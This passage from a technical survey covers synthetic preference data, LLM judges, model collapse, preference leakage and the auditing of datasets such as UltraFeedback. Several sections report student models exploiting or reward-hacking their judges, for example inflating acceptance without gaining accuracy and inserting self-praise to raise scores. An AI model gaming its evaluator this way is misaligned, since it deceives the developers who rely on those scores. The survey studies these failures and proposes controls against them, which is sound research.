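| Round | Share of answers with the feature, anchored to the last model | Share, anchored to the first model |
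|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 23% | 15% |
| 3 | 33% | 15% |
| 4 | 45% | 15% |
| 5 | 58% | 15% |

With a moving anchor, the factors multiply, so five rounds at the same $\beta$ have the same effect as one round at $\beta/5$. The overall penalty is therefore five times weaker, even though it stays the same within each round. With a fixed anchor and an unchanged judge, the best possible student is the same in every round, so further rounds add nothing.

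The bias behind these figures can be very small. If $\beta$ is 0.1, then $b$ is 0.05, and by the Bradley–Terry formula the judge picks the answer with the praise in 51.2% of comparisons between otherwise equal answers. Distinguishing that from an even split would take about 6,000 comparisons, so an audit of one round's labels would probably miss it. Counting the feature after every round would make the rise from 10% to 58% obvious.

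The calculation assumes that training reaches its ideal endpoint and that the judge's bonus for a feature never changes. Real training usually stops short of that endpoint, and the bonus may shrink when the feature appears everywhere.

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, ran an experiment close to this comparison. They gave small models a trait, such as superstitious optimism, then ran repeated cycles of DPO with the latest model's answers as the chosen responses and the original model's as the rejected ones. When each cycle continued from the last model and used it as the reference, the trait grew stronger across a wide range of settings and became extreme in some runs. When each cycle restarted from the original model, the trait mostly did not grow. The one exception used a constant learning rate and a large dataset, and the growth stopped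 after the second cycle.

This matches the pattern in the table but cannot confirm its numbers, because restarting changes the model's initial parameters as well as the anchor, and the experiment had no judge with a known bonus. Supervised fine-tuning, where each new model only imitated the previous one's answers, rarely strengthened a trait. Roe and colleagues suggest that each round of imitation weakens the trait slightly, whereas continued DPO keeps moving the model in the same direction.

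### A student that exploits its judge

Even when the judge is fixed, the student's answers keep changing, and training favours whatever kinds of answer the judge overrates. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured this effect. Qwen3-4B answered grade-school mathematics problems and then judged its own answers. DPO used the accepted answers as chosen and the refused ones as rejected. Zhou used the known solutions only to check the final answers, not in prompts or training.

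After two rounds of training, the judge accepted 94% of answers, up from 72%, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones, the inflation disappeared and accuracy rose by three percentage points, so the judge's verdicts caused the inflation, not DPO.

If $a$ is the share of correct answers, $T$ the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and $F$ the share of wrong answers that it accepts, its overall acceptance rate is

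$$p = a\,T + (1-a)\,F$$

A judge can overstate the student's accuracy, $a$, by at most $1-a$, which happens when it accepts every answer. Zhou deliberately kept $a$ low by making the student answer without reasoning first. When the student could reason, it was right about 84% of the time and the judge overstated its accuracy by only 9 points. On a test of common falsehoods, where the model already did well, the judge did not overstate accuracy at all. The judge can therefore overstate accuracy most on tasks the student usually gets wrong, which are often the tasks a developer most wants to improve.

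The new errors also misled models that had played no part in the training. The share of the student's wrong answers accepted by a Llama judge rose from 48% before training to 57% afterwards, and the share accepted by a Gemma judge rose from 76% to 92%. Requiring Qwen, Llama and Gemma all to agree still let through 55% of the wrong answers in the most favourable run. When that unanimous panel was used as the training judge, its acceptance of wrong answers rose from 41% to 73%. If the members of a panel share a weakness, the student can satisfy them all by exploiting it. A larger Qwen model outside the panel also accepted wrong answers more often.

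Exploitation can occur without training. Zhou had a small model write 16 programs for each coding problem and kept the one the judge scored highest. Compared with taking a single program, this raised the judge's overstatement from 20 to 59 percentage points, while the share that passed hidden tests rose only from 27% to 29%. Training doesn't always lead to exploitation either. With a Gemma student, it appeared in three of five otherwise identical runs, so one clean run is weak evidence that a recipe is safe.

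Rubrics are also vulnerable. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) planted a known bias in a judge that scored answers against a rubric, and compared its scores with those of an unbiased copy during training. It tested four biases (towards certain words, formatting, tone and self-praise) on two datasets. In six of the eight combinations, the biased score kept rising after the unbiased one had levelled off or begun to fall. In the other two, the student may have produced the favoured behaviour too rarely for training to reinforce it. More training might have changed the outcome.

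Self-praise also occurs outside laboratory examples. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports that the developers' model for simulating software environments could raise its scores by inserting phrases that praised its own output. Reward models can be exploited in similar ways. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five strong reward models and found that biases related to length, flattery, overconfidence and the style of particular models remain.

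The sign to look for is a widening gap between the judge's scores and a check the judge never influences, such as known answers, program tests or a small set of human verdicts. Surface features such as length are less dependable, since the wrong answers the judge accepted became shorter in Zhou's main experiment, while outputs became longer in the exploited Gemma runs.

### Outputs that become the next model's data

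Variety can shrink even when no judge selects the outputs. Suppose one answer in 1,000 has an unusual style, and each new model learns only from 1,000 outputs from the previous model. The chance that none of those outputs has the style is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. If that happens, the next model has no example of the style to learn from, and the loss carries over to later models.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, call this process model collapse. Rare material disappears first, and eventually the outputs cover a narrow range that bears little resemblance to the original data. In their language experiment, they fine-tuned a small model, OPT-125m, on Wikipedia text, had it generate continuations, trained the next model on those, and repeated the process. When they kept none of the original text, later models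 became worse at predicting real text. Those models produced more text that was highly probable under the first model, plus some strange passages it would almost never have produced. When they also gave every generation a random 10% of the original text, performance declined only slightly, although these models also trained for twice as many passes over the data.

Developers rarely throw away all their old data, however. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared replacing the data in every generation with adding to it. They trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on short children's stories. Test error rose when each generation's stories replaced the previous set, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to all the earlier ones. The larger amount of data did not fully explain this difference, because error also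 rose, though more slowly, when the models were trained on sets as large as the accumulated ones but made up entirely of new synthetic stories.

In a simple linear model, if each generation's data replace the previous data, every generation adds the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. If the data accumulate instead, generation $i$ adds only $1/i^2$ as much error as the first. Since $1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + \dots$ never exceeds 1.65, the total stays below 1.65 times the first generation's error. Accumulating data worked less well for image models trained on faces, whose error still rose slowly and which stopped producing details such as glasses.

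GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories in this experiment. The result is therefore evidence for keeping a fixed body of good data, but it doesn't show that humans must have written that data.

Critics doubt that accumulation prevents model collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes one result in which collapse persisted in mixtures of real and synthetic data, and an argument that accumulation only delays it. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) finds that under standard statistical assumptions, accumulation prevents collapse even as the share of real data shrinks towards zero. Without those assumptions, collapse can come arbitrarily fast in artificially constructed cases.

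Part of the disagreement is over the definition of collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues count collapse as avoided if error stays within a limit. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) counts it as having occurred if a model is much worse than one trained on the same amount of natural data. A model whose error levels off at a poor value has therefore collapsed under the second definition but not the first. *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) criticizes this kind of confusion. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) adds that averages over many runs are a poor guide, because a developer normally trains a large model only once and must use the result.

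Nobody in this dispute recommends replacing all the original data. The effect of selecting which outputs to keep is less settled, and it matters more for preference training. A filter can remove errors, but *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites a finding that biased selection can speed up collapse.

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) analysed selection by preference mathematically in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. In their model, a generator produces many candidates, someone picks one according to the Bradley–Terry model, and the next generator learns from the picks. With many candidates, $t$ rounds have the same effect as a single round of RLHF with $\beta = 1/t$. This is another form of the moving anchor in the illustration. Over repeated rounds, the average reward approaches its maximum and the differences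 in reward between outputs vanish. The effect appeared in an image experiment in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), where each round the model produced more aeroplanes, the class that the simulated users liked best.

Ferbach and colleagues also prove that adding reference data in every round keeps the generator within a bounded distance of that data, while its average reward stays above the starting level. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, propose a remedy that needs no real data. They alternate between two reward functions, using one with probability $q$ and the other with probability $1-q$. Let $\kappa$, a number between 0 and 1, describe how far each reward also favours the other's preferred outputs. If $\kappa$ is the same in both directions and small enough, the share of outputs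 that suit the reward used with probability $q$ ends up between

$$\frac{q-\kappa}{1-\kappa} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{q}{1-\kappa}$$

With $q = 0.5$ and $\kappa = 0.2$, this is between 37.5% and 62.5%, so neither kind of output disappears. But outputs that neither reward ranks near the top do disappear, which leaves two clusters of answers from the original range.

A shrinking range of answers can be hard to measure. In their DPO experiments, Roe and colleagues tracked the branching factor, which reflects how many continuations of a text are likely under the model. It rose at first as the trait grew stronger, so the wording was becoming less predictable even as more answers expressed the same outlook. In one of the runs they examined closely, average sentence length had collapsed by the fourth cycle, although another model's coherence ratings had dropped only a little. Developers should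 therefore give the student the same prompts after every round, sample several answers to each, and count distinct positions, formats and rare but valid answers as well as distinct words.

### An evaluator related to the generator

Developers use an evaluator's grades to decide which data, judge or recipe to keep for the next round. If the evaluator is related to the model that wrote the training data, it may reward a student model for picking up familiar habits. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named this effect in *Preference Leakage*. It differs from self-preference bias because the evaluator is grading another model's text.

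They took 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts and had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each write a full set of answers. Copies of the same pretrained model then learned to imitate one set each, which produced three students that differed only in their teacher. The teachers then acted as evaluators and compared the students. For two students $i$ and $j$, with teachers of the same names, let $W(i,j)$ be the win rate that evaluator $j$ gives student $i$. The leakage score is

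$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{W(i,i) - A_i}{A_i} + \frac{W(j,j) - A_j}{A_j}\right]$$

where $A_i$ is the average of the two evaluators' win rates for student $i$, and $A_j$ the same for student $j$. If each evaluator gave its own student a win rate of 61.8% and the other student 38.2%, the score would be 23.6%. That was the actual score for GPT-4o and Gemini with Mistral 7B as the student.

Li and colleagues then varied how the evaluator and the generator were related:

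| Relationship between generator and evaluator | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| Inheritance: the generator had trained on the evaluator's outputs, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family and series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

Inheritance is the worrying case because the two models can have different names and makers. A developer who avoids GPT-4o as an evaluator could still use data from an open model that was trained on GPT-4o's answers.

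The effect is not universal. For GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, the score was −0.1% with Mistral students and 1.7% with Qwen students. A score near zero can mean no leakage, but the measure only compares two evaluators, so it could also mean that they have the same preferences. The table above covers one pair of teachers and one student model, so its ranking of relationships is more reliable than its exact figures.

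The most relevant result for preference data is that labels from a related model seem to leak much less than text from one. Imitating a teacher's answers gave the score of 23.6%, while in a separate test, DPO on teachers' rankings of existing UltraFeedback responses gave 5.2%. However, the students in the DPO test had first trained on human-written answers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the labels. When related data made up only part of the training set, leakage grew with its share, and there was no safe threshold.

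Much of the effect comes from style. The evaluators could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, but a small trained classifier told the three students apart 82.4% of the time, against 33% by chance. In a later test, another model rewrote the answers to remove their style but keep their content, and the score for the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Leakage was also stronger on subjective questions than on mathematics.

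Each of these experiments covers one round of training. It is reasonable to infer that leakage builds up over several rounds, since a developer who repeatedly keeps the recipe with the best grade will keep choosing data that suits the evaluator, but Li and colleagues did not test this. A practical sign of leakage is that the student gains much more under a related evaluator than under an unrelated one or with people. Public leaderboards provide only limited evidence. Three Vicuna models, which learned from ChatGPT conversations, ranked on average 1.33 places higher on a board graded by GPT-4 than on one based on human votes.

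### Controls that have evidence behind them

Keeping the anchor fixed is the easiest way to protect against a bias that compounds. Roe and colleagues' restarts support this, and the calculation shows why it should work. But a fixed anchor also limits good habits. If correct citations start at 10% and earn the same bonus as praise, they also stop at 15%. A developer who wants more change can lower $\beta$ and openly accept the larger movement, or move the anchor only after a round has passed an independent check.

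Known answers to a small share of prompts can stop a model from exploiting its evaluator. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model trained on an evaluator's yes-or-no verdicts improved at first, but then its accuracy fell sharply while its reward kept rising. Supplying correct answers for either 10% or 1% of the prompts prevented this collapse. Most preference datasets contain some prompts with checkable answers, so this precaution takes little extra work.

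The judge can also work out its own answer first. In Zhou's tests, a judge told to recompute the solution and reject anything doubtful still accepted 71.9% of the exploited student's wrong answers, but a judge that had to write down its own answer before comparing accepted 1.2%. Zhou also trained a student with a judge that solved each problem without seeing the student's answer, and acceptance of wrong answers stayed at zero in the audit sample. This prevented false progress, but the student's accuracy did not rise. The method also needs a judge that can solve the problem. On the coding task, it made a small judge's overstatement slightly worse, and nobody has yet shown how to apply it to requests for advice or poems.

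The evidence favours preserving variety by keeping the original data and adding to it. The amount of real data matters, and so does the kind of threat. In the aeroplane experiment, mixing in a limited amount of real data failed to protect the model when attackers deliberately corrupted the preference labels. Merging human comparisons with synthetic pairs brought no average gain in the fixed-budget study, so a developer may get more from keeping some fresh human comparisons out of training and using them to test the judge. If people label a new random sample of the student's answers after every round, the developer can check whether the judge still agrees with them on the kind of text the student now writes. An old test set is unsuitable for this because it contains none of the student's new habits.

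The evaluator should be unrelated to the generator and the judge in training data as well as brand, which is possible only if someone has recorded where the data came from. If no such evaluator is available, correcting the grades works better than telling the model to be fair. Li and colleagues used human-labelled comparisons to measure how much more often GPT-4 wrongly favoured its student models than it wrongly favoured their opponents. The difference was 17.8 points with no correction, 18.3 with a prompt intended to reduce the bias, and 7.3 after they calibrated the scores on a separate set of examples.

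## Auditing a dataset that can be read

In November 2023, Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling software, noticed that some of the worst responses in UltraFeedback had the highest possible score. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, had already trained a popular chat model, Zephyr-7B-beta, on the dataset.

GPT-4 rated the four responses to each prompt side by side on four aspects. In a separate step, it wrote a critique of each response and gave it an overall score out of 10. Zephyr's developers used the overall score to pick the chosen response for each prompt. Argilla's staff sorted the chosen responses by that score, read the ones at the top, and found many of them poor. When they displayed GPT-4's critiques beside the scores, they saw that some responses with a score of 10 had harsh critiques.

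Argilla reported the bug to the dataset's makers and set out to clean the data. One of its developers, dvsrepo (2023), told colleagues in *Curate UltraFeedack dataset's overall_score* that responses that had earned a 1 or less appeared with high scores such as 10, 8 or 7.5. To find the affected cases, the developers ran the critiques through a small model that classifies text as positive or negative. Scores and sentiment should rise together, and over nearly the whole dataset they did, with a correlation of 0.35. With a cut-off score of 9, which left 9,964 prompts, the correlation was −0.60. About 1,800 prompts had a top score and a clearly negative critique, and Argilla put the number of faulty cases at about 2,000 in its announcement. Both counts are rough because the sentiment model made mistakes. For example, it labelled a complaint that the response contained no output as positive, with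 99% confidence.

Argilla stopped using the overall score and ranked the responses by the mean of the four aspect ratings. Argilla's *Introducing Notus* reports that this changed the chosen response for around 30,000 of 63,000 prompts, about 15 times the number of faulty scores. Most of the changes therefore came from the difference between asking GPT-4 for an overall score and asking it for aspect ratings, not from the bug.

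The new labels made surprisingly little difference to a model trained on them. Argilla used them to train a model called Notus, following Zephyr's recipe except for a few corrected settings. On AlpacaEval, Notus had a win rate of 91.4% and Zephyr 90.6%, but each figure is uncertain by about two points because the test has 805 prompts. On MT-Bench, Notus scored 7.30 and Zephyr 7.34. Some of the old labels were plainly wrong, but these scores don't show that correcting them produced a better model.

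Cui and colleagues had seen a related difference without knowing about the bug. Their reward model predicted human preferences correctly 71.0% of the time when trained on the mean ratings and 69.9% when trained on the overall scores. On questions answered with web search, the figures were 65.2% and 62.0%. They suggested that narrow ratings are more precise, and that judging four responses together keeps the standard consistent. The faulty overall scores could also have contributed.

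Users found the benchmark contamination at about the same time. In *UltraFeedback contamination with TruthfulQA*, posted to a public leaderboard under the name natolambert, Lambert warned that the TruthfulQA prompts in the data probably inflated models' scores on that test. In Interconnects' *RLHF progress*, he adds that Zephyr and Ai2's Tülu 2 had some of the best TruthfulQA scores in their class. UltraFeedback's makers had disclosed that they included these prompts, but Argilla didn't know this when it trained Notus. Ai2 and Argilla later published cleaned copies. The older copies remained in circulation, and in *TruthfulQA contamination*, YodelJudo had to ask the makers of another model whether they had filtered theirs.

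The dataset's makers had run their own human check, in which three students compared 400 pairs, but only 100 of those pairs came from UltraFeedback. If about 3% of prompts had a faulty score, a sample of 100 would contain around three such prompts. GPT-4 and the students disagreed on about 40% of pairs, so three more disagreements would not have stood out.

### An order of work

The case suggests an order for an audit, from the cheapest check to the most expensive:

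1. Check the provenance fields, then look for duplicates and leaked test questions.
2. Measure how well a trivial rule, such as "the longer response wins", predicts the labels.
3. Have people relabel a random sample without seeing the stored labels.
4. Have a second, unrelated judge label the whole dataset, and use the human sample to correct its verdicts.
5. Train a small student on the data and test it.

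Checking for duplicates comes first because they would distort every later percentage. The human sample comes before the second judge because it is needed to tell how far to trust that judge.

### Provenance, duplicates and leaks

After counting empty provenance fields, an auditor can compare fields that should agree, which is how Argilla found the scoring fault. If a dataset stores reasons alongside scores, the auditor can have a model predict each score from the written reason, then list the entries where the predicted and stored scores differ most. Even without written reasons, an auditor can read the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring responses in an afternoon. For a copied dataset, the auditor also needs to find out which version of the original it came from and whether anyone later reported faults in that version.

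*When Audit Quality Fails to Predict Downstream Utility* (Ha Xuan, Tran-Truong and Le, 2026) checks for duplicates and leaks by taking the highest of three similarity scores. The first measures exact overlap of ten-word sequences. The second uses MinHash, a fast way to estimate the share of short word sequences that two texts have in common, which catches copies with small edits. The third compares embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and can catch paraphrases.

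The embedding measure needs a cut-off that separates paraphrases from questions that are only similar, which *Tulu 3* could not find. Ha Xuan and colleagues set theirs using text from a language outside their main experiment, so that 99% of ordinary sentences scored below it. This limits false alarms to about 1% if the new data resembles that text, but it doesn't measure how many leaks the check misses. An auditor can estimate that by adding paraphrases of a hundred test questions to the dataset and counting how many the check misses.

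### Shortcuts that predict the label

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label without any judgement of quality. The simplest test is to count how often the longer response is the chosen one. In 100,000 pairs, a result of 60% is accurate to within 0.3 points, so chance can't explain the difference from 50%. But the longer response may also be better, so the count has to be compared with human labels on a sample of the pairs. If the longer response is chosen in 60% of that sample under the stored labels and 52% under the human ones, the stored labels are probably biased towards length.

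The earlier classifier test for formatting cues can also cover length, stock phrases and which model generated each response. Ha Xuan and colleagues run a version of it on single texts, using length, label-related words, names and signs of a template, and treat an AUROC above 0.70 as a warning. Pairs that share a prompt should all go in the same set, either training or test, because otherwise the classifier can score well by memorizing prompts.

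The order in which a file stores the two responses can also be a shortcut. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, Cui and colleagues found that SteamSHP, a reward model that reads both responses at once, was right 72.0% of the time when the chosen response came first and 38.8% when it came second. If every record lists the chosen response first, the order has to be shuffled before training or testing such a model.

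### Describing in words what the labels reward

A classifier can only use features that somebody thought to list. Three recent methods propose the features themselves.

Inverse Constitutional AI, which Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues introduced in 2024, reverses Constitutional AI by deriving principles from preferences. A language model proposes rules that might explain the labels on preference pairs, such as "choose the response that gives a concrete example". The program groups similar rules and keeps one from each group. A model then applies each rule to many pairs, and the program discards rules that rarely apply or often favour the rejected response. As a test, a judge is given only the remaining rules and has to reproduce the original labels. If it succeeds, the rules summarise the labels well, but they aren't necessarily the labeller's reasons, because different sets of rules can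 fit the same labels.

Feedback Forensics, a later tool from some of the same researchers, measures named traits. For each pair, a model decides which response shows more of a trait, such as confidence or friendliness, or that neither does. The tool scores the trait by multiplying how often the two responses differ in it by how well it matches the labels in those pairs, corrected for chance. Suppose responses differ in friendliness in 40% of pairs, and the friendlier one wins 70% of those. If the winners are evenly split between first and second place, the chance-corrected agreement is 0.4 and the score is 0.16. A trait that wins 95% of the time but differs in only 5% of pairs scores 0.045. Friendliness will probably affect a student model more, even though it predicts the winner less reliably, because it differs in many more pairs.

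Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, start without a list of traits. They subtract the embedding of one response in each pair from that of the other and train a sparse autoencoder on the differences. This small network has to describe each difference with only a few active features. A language model reads the pairs in which a feature is strongest and describes that feature. A simple statistical model then estimates how each feature affects the label.

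This method separates what a dataset can measure from what its labellers prefer. If the responses never differ in politeness, the labels can't be used to tell whether labellers prefer it. Across seven datasets, a few features accounted for most of what a much less transparent model could predict. Reddit users preferred jokes and informality, while the labellers of two assistant datasets disliked them. Visitors to a public chatbot-comparison site tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. Relabelling the harmful examples made a model trained on the data much safer without lowering its general performance, which is good evidence that the method had found a real cause of the unsafe behaviour.

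All three methods depend on a language model to write or apply the descriptions, and that model may overlook a bias it shares with the original judge. An auditor can test a description by editing one response so that only the named feature changes, then asking the original judge again.

### How many pairs people should relabel

Suppose people relabel 400 random pairs and agree with the stored label on 320. The measured agreement $\hat{p}$ is 80%, and the usual 95% margin of error for $n$ pairs is

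$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{400}} \approx 0.039$$

The true rate is therefore probably between 76.1% and 83.9%. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many labels. A sample of 400 pairs is about as informative for a dataset of a million pairs as for one of 20,000.

The same formula helps in reading published audits. *Helpful or Safe?* reports 45.2% agreement for the safety scorer on 500 pairs. The margin is 4.4 points, so the result is only just distinguishable from chance (50%).

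An estimate for part of a sample is less precise than one for the whole sample. If the 400 pairs come equally from ten prompt sources, each source has 40 pairs, and an agreement rate of 80% within one source has a margin of error of 12.4 points. A developer who suspects a problem with the coding prompts should draw a separate sample of them.

Rare faults need a different calculation. If a fault affects a share $f$ of the pairs, the chance that none of $n$ random pairs has it is $(1-f)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest share that a clean sample leaves plausible:

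$$f = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If an audit of 400 pairs finds no faults, the upper limit on the fault rate, $f$, is about 0.75%, so a dataset of 100,000 pairs could still contain about 750 faulty ones. Lowering that limit to 100 faulty pairs would require auditing about 3,000 pairs and finding no faults.

UltraFeedback's fault was common enough to find this way. At a rate of about 3%, it would appear around 13 times in a random sample of 400, although a reviewer would need to see the score and the critique as well as the two responses to notice it. Argilla found cases much faster by sorting by score and searching the extremes, but a random sample is needed to estimate how common a fault is.

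Human labels contain errors too, as the earlier evidence on inconsistent raters shows, so 80% agreement doesn't mean that 80% of the stored labels are right. If people pick the better response with probability $b$, and their errors are unrelated to those in the dataset, an agreement rate $p$ implies that the share of correct stored labels is

$$a = \frac{p - (1-b)}{2b - 1}$$

With $p$ at 80%, $a$ is 80% if people never err, 87.5% if they are right 90% of the time, and 100% if they are right 80% of the time. Without an estimate of $b$, an auditor can't distinguish a perfect dataset from one in which a fifth of the labels are wrong. Auditors can estimate $b$ by having two or three people label each pair. At the prices given earlier, $1.30 to $10 a label, three labels on each of 400 pairs cost between $1,560 and $12,000.

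### What a second judge adds

A second judge can label all 100,000 pairs for roughly $1,000, but its agreement with the first is weak evidence that the labels are correct, because the two may share a bias. Cui and colleagues had GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet and people compare their trained models' responses with those of rival models. On one set of chat prompts, their models' win rate was 73.5% when Claude judged, 61.0% when GPT-4 judged and only 46.3% when people judged. Each test set had at most 100 pairs, and people declared more ties than GPT-4 did. Even so, checking GPT-4 only against Claude would have suggested that GPT-4 was too strict with these models, while people's verdicts suggest it was too generous.

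Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines many cheap verdicts with a few trusted ones. The judge checks every stored label, and people check a random sample. The estimate is the judge's rate over the whole dataset plus a correction for its average error on the sample:

$$\hat{a} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(h_j - f_j)$$

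Here $N$ is the number of pairs in the dataset and $n$ is the number that people relabelled. For each pair, $f$ is 1 if the second judge agrees with the stored label and 0 if not, and $h$ is defined the same way for the human label.

Suppose the judge agrees with 86% of all 100,000 labels. On the 400 sampled pairs, it agrees with 352 labels (88%), while people agree with 320 (80%). Subtracting this 8-point difference from 86% gives an estimate of 78%. The margin of error depends on how often the judge and the people differ. If they differ on 48 of the 400 pairs, the margin is 3.3 points, compared with 3.9 using the human labels alone. Matching that 3.3-point margin with human labels alone would take about 560 of them.

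A bad judge makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. If the two differed on 80 pairs instead of 48, the margin would be 4.3 points, wider than it would be without the judge. A later version of the method avoids this by multiplying the judge's verdicts by a weight estimated from the sample, which is near zero for a useless judge.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) takes another route and corrects for two error rates. Sensitivity is the share of correct labels that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of wrong labels that it rejects. In the example, suppose the judge accepts 312 of the 320 labels that people accept (97.5%) and rejects 40 of the 80 that they reject (50%). The standard correction then gives

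$$\frac{0.86 + 0.50 - 1}{0.975 + 0.50 - 1} \approx 0.758$$

or 75.8%, with a margin of about 6 points. The margin is wider largely because the specificity rests on only 80 pairs. The paper also proposes an adaptive way of choosing which calibration examples to collect, which narrows the interval. This kind of correction is most useful when the human-checked pairs are not a random sample of the dataset, though it then assumes that the judge's two error rates are the same in both places.

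Both methods improve the estimate for the dataset as a whole. Neither identifies which labels are wrong.

### Why a judge saves so few human labels

How much a judge can reduce the number of human labels needed depends mainly on its accuracy. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction method can reduce that number by more than half. They study model evaluation, but the reasoning also applies to an audit if the stored labels replace the model's answers.

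A simple case shows where the limit comes from. With the weighted version of prediction-powered inference and a very large dataset, each human label does the work of

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

labels, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the human and judge verdicts on the stored labels. Take 100 pairs, of which 80 have correct labels, and a second judge that is also right on 80. The best case for the auditor is that the judge's 20 errors all fall on pairs with correct labels. The judge then rejects all 20 wrong labels, but it also rejects 20 correct ones, so each of its rejections is as likely to be mistaken as justified.

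In that best case $\rho^2$ is 0.375, and each human label counts as 1.6. More generally, if the stored labels and the judge are each right with probability $a$, a human label counts as at most $2a$, and so never as more than 2. (This leaves out judges that are nearly always wrong, which would be just as informative with their answers reversed but which nobody would use.) If the two sets of errors are unrelated, each human label in the example counts as only 1.36, so 400 count as 544. Dorner and colleagues found that the savings in their experiments were smaller than the theoretical limit.

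The limit disappears if the second judge is clearly better than the first. In the same example, a judge that is right 95% of the time, with errors unrelated to those in the labels, would make each human label count as about 3.7. A current model checking UltraFeedback may be that much better than the 2023 GPT-4 that labelled it. But a developer who labels new data with the best available judge has no better one to check it with, and will need nearly as many human labels as before.

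### Testing whether a judge can replace a person

Some auditors want to know whether a judge can take over the relabelling altogether. The alternative annotator test of Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, gives that question a statistical form. It needs a modest set of items, each labelled by at least three people:

1. Leave one person out.
2. On each item, measure how well the judge agrees with the remaining people, and how well the person left out agrees with them.
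3. Count how often the judge does at least as well as that person, and how often the person does at least as well as the judge.
4. Test whether the judge's share is higher than the person's share minus an allowance. The allowance reflects the money and time the judge saves, so it is larger for experts than for crowdworkers.
5. Repeat this for every person. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

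The UltraFeedback check gives a rough idea of the result for GPT-4, although the real test needs the verdicts on every item. GPT-4 agreed with each pair of students more often, on average, than the remaining student did. The rates were 60.0% against 56.4% for the first student, 59.2% against 56.8% for the second, and 60.0% against 55.1% for the third.

A judge that passes represents the group about as well as one of its members does, but the group may still be wrong. On reasoning questions, Cui and colleagues had an expert work out the correct answers. The students' verdicts were close to the expert's, while GPT-4 recorded more losses and fewer ties. An average over all kinds of prompt would have hidden this difference, so the test should be run separately on each kind. Calderon and colleagues tried six models with four ways of prompting on ten datasets. They found that models could replace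 people on some tasks but not others, and that the prompt affected how good a judge was.

### Training a small student

The last step is to test how the data affects a model trained on it. The auditor trains one copy of a small model on the dataset and another on a known alternative, then tests both. A useful alternative keeps the same pairs but always labels the longer response as chosen. If the two models do equally well, the judge's labels have added little beyond a preference for length.

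The tests should cover more than chat. Cui and colleagues trained their student by reinforcement learning, using a reward model trained partly on UltraFeedback. Its win rate rose by 16.8 points on three chat tests graded by GPT-4, but its average on eleven capability measures rose only from 63.3 to 64.3, and its score on one of them fell from 85.0 to 83.5. GPT-4 had also rated the training data, so the chat tests carried a risk of preference leakage. Interconnects reports that preference training on UltraFeedback made both Zephyr and Tülu 2 much worse on a multilingual question-answering test.

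Several groups have used this method to compare open preference datasets. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, trained the same model on more than a dozen of them. The choice of data mattered more than the training algorithm, and synthetic data with a separate rating for each aspect did best, which supports Argilla's decision to use those ratings. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, compared datasets by size, by how robust training is to wrong labels, and by how much information the pairs contain. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data is the Algorithm*, labelled every example in five datasets by task and quality, and used a reward model to check the order of each pair. They then selected a mixture that was smaller than the best single dataset and gave better results.

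Ha Xuan and colleagues found a case where an audit did not pick out better training data, although the last result suggests that it can. They generated synthetic examples for news-topic and sentiment classification in four African languages, which gave eight combinations of task and language. For each combination, they selected 64 synthetic examples with each of five methods, and trained a classifier on each selection together with 64 real examples. The table gives averages over the eight combinations. Macro-F1 measures how well the classifier finds each category without false alarms, averaged over the categories.

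| Selection method | Labels a judge accepted | Examples that failed an audit check | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 64 generated | 76.7% | 48.6% | 0.167 |
| Highest judged quality | 89.0% | 24.6% | 0.202 |
| Quality, complexity and variety | 86.9% | 29.9% | 0.128 |
| Audit filter, then random choice | 83.6% | 10.9% | 0.133 |
| Audit filter, then ranking by audit scores | 90.4% | 16.2% | 0.163 |

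The method with the most accurate labels did no better than taking the first 64 examples. Within the eight combinations, the rank correlation between label accuracy and Macro-F1 averaged 0.04 and was positive in four and negative in four.

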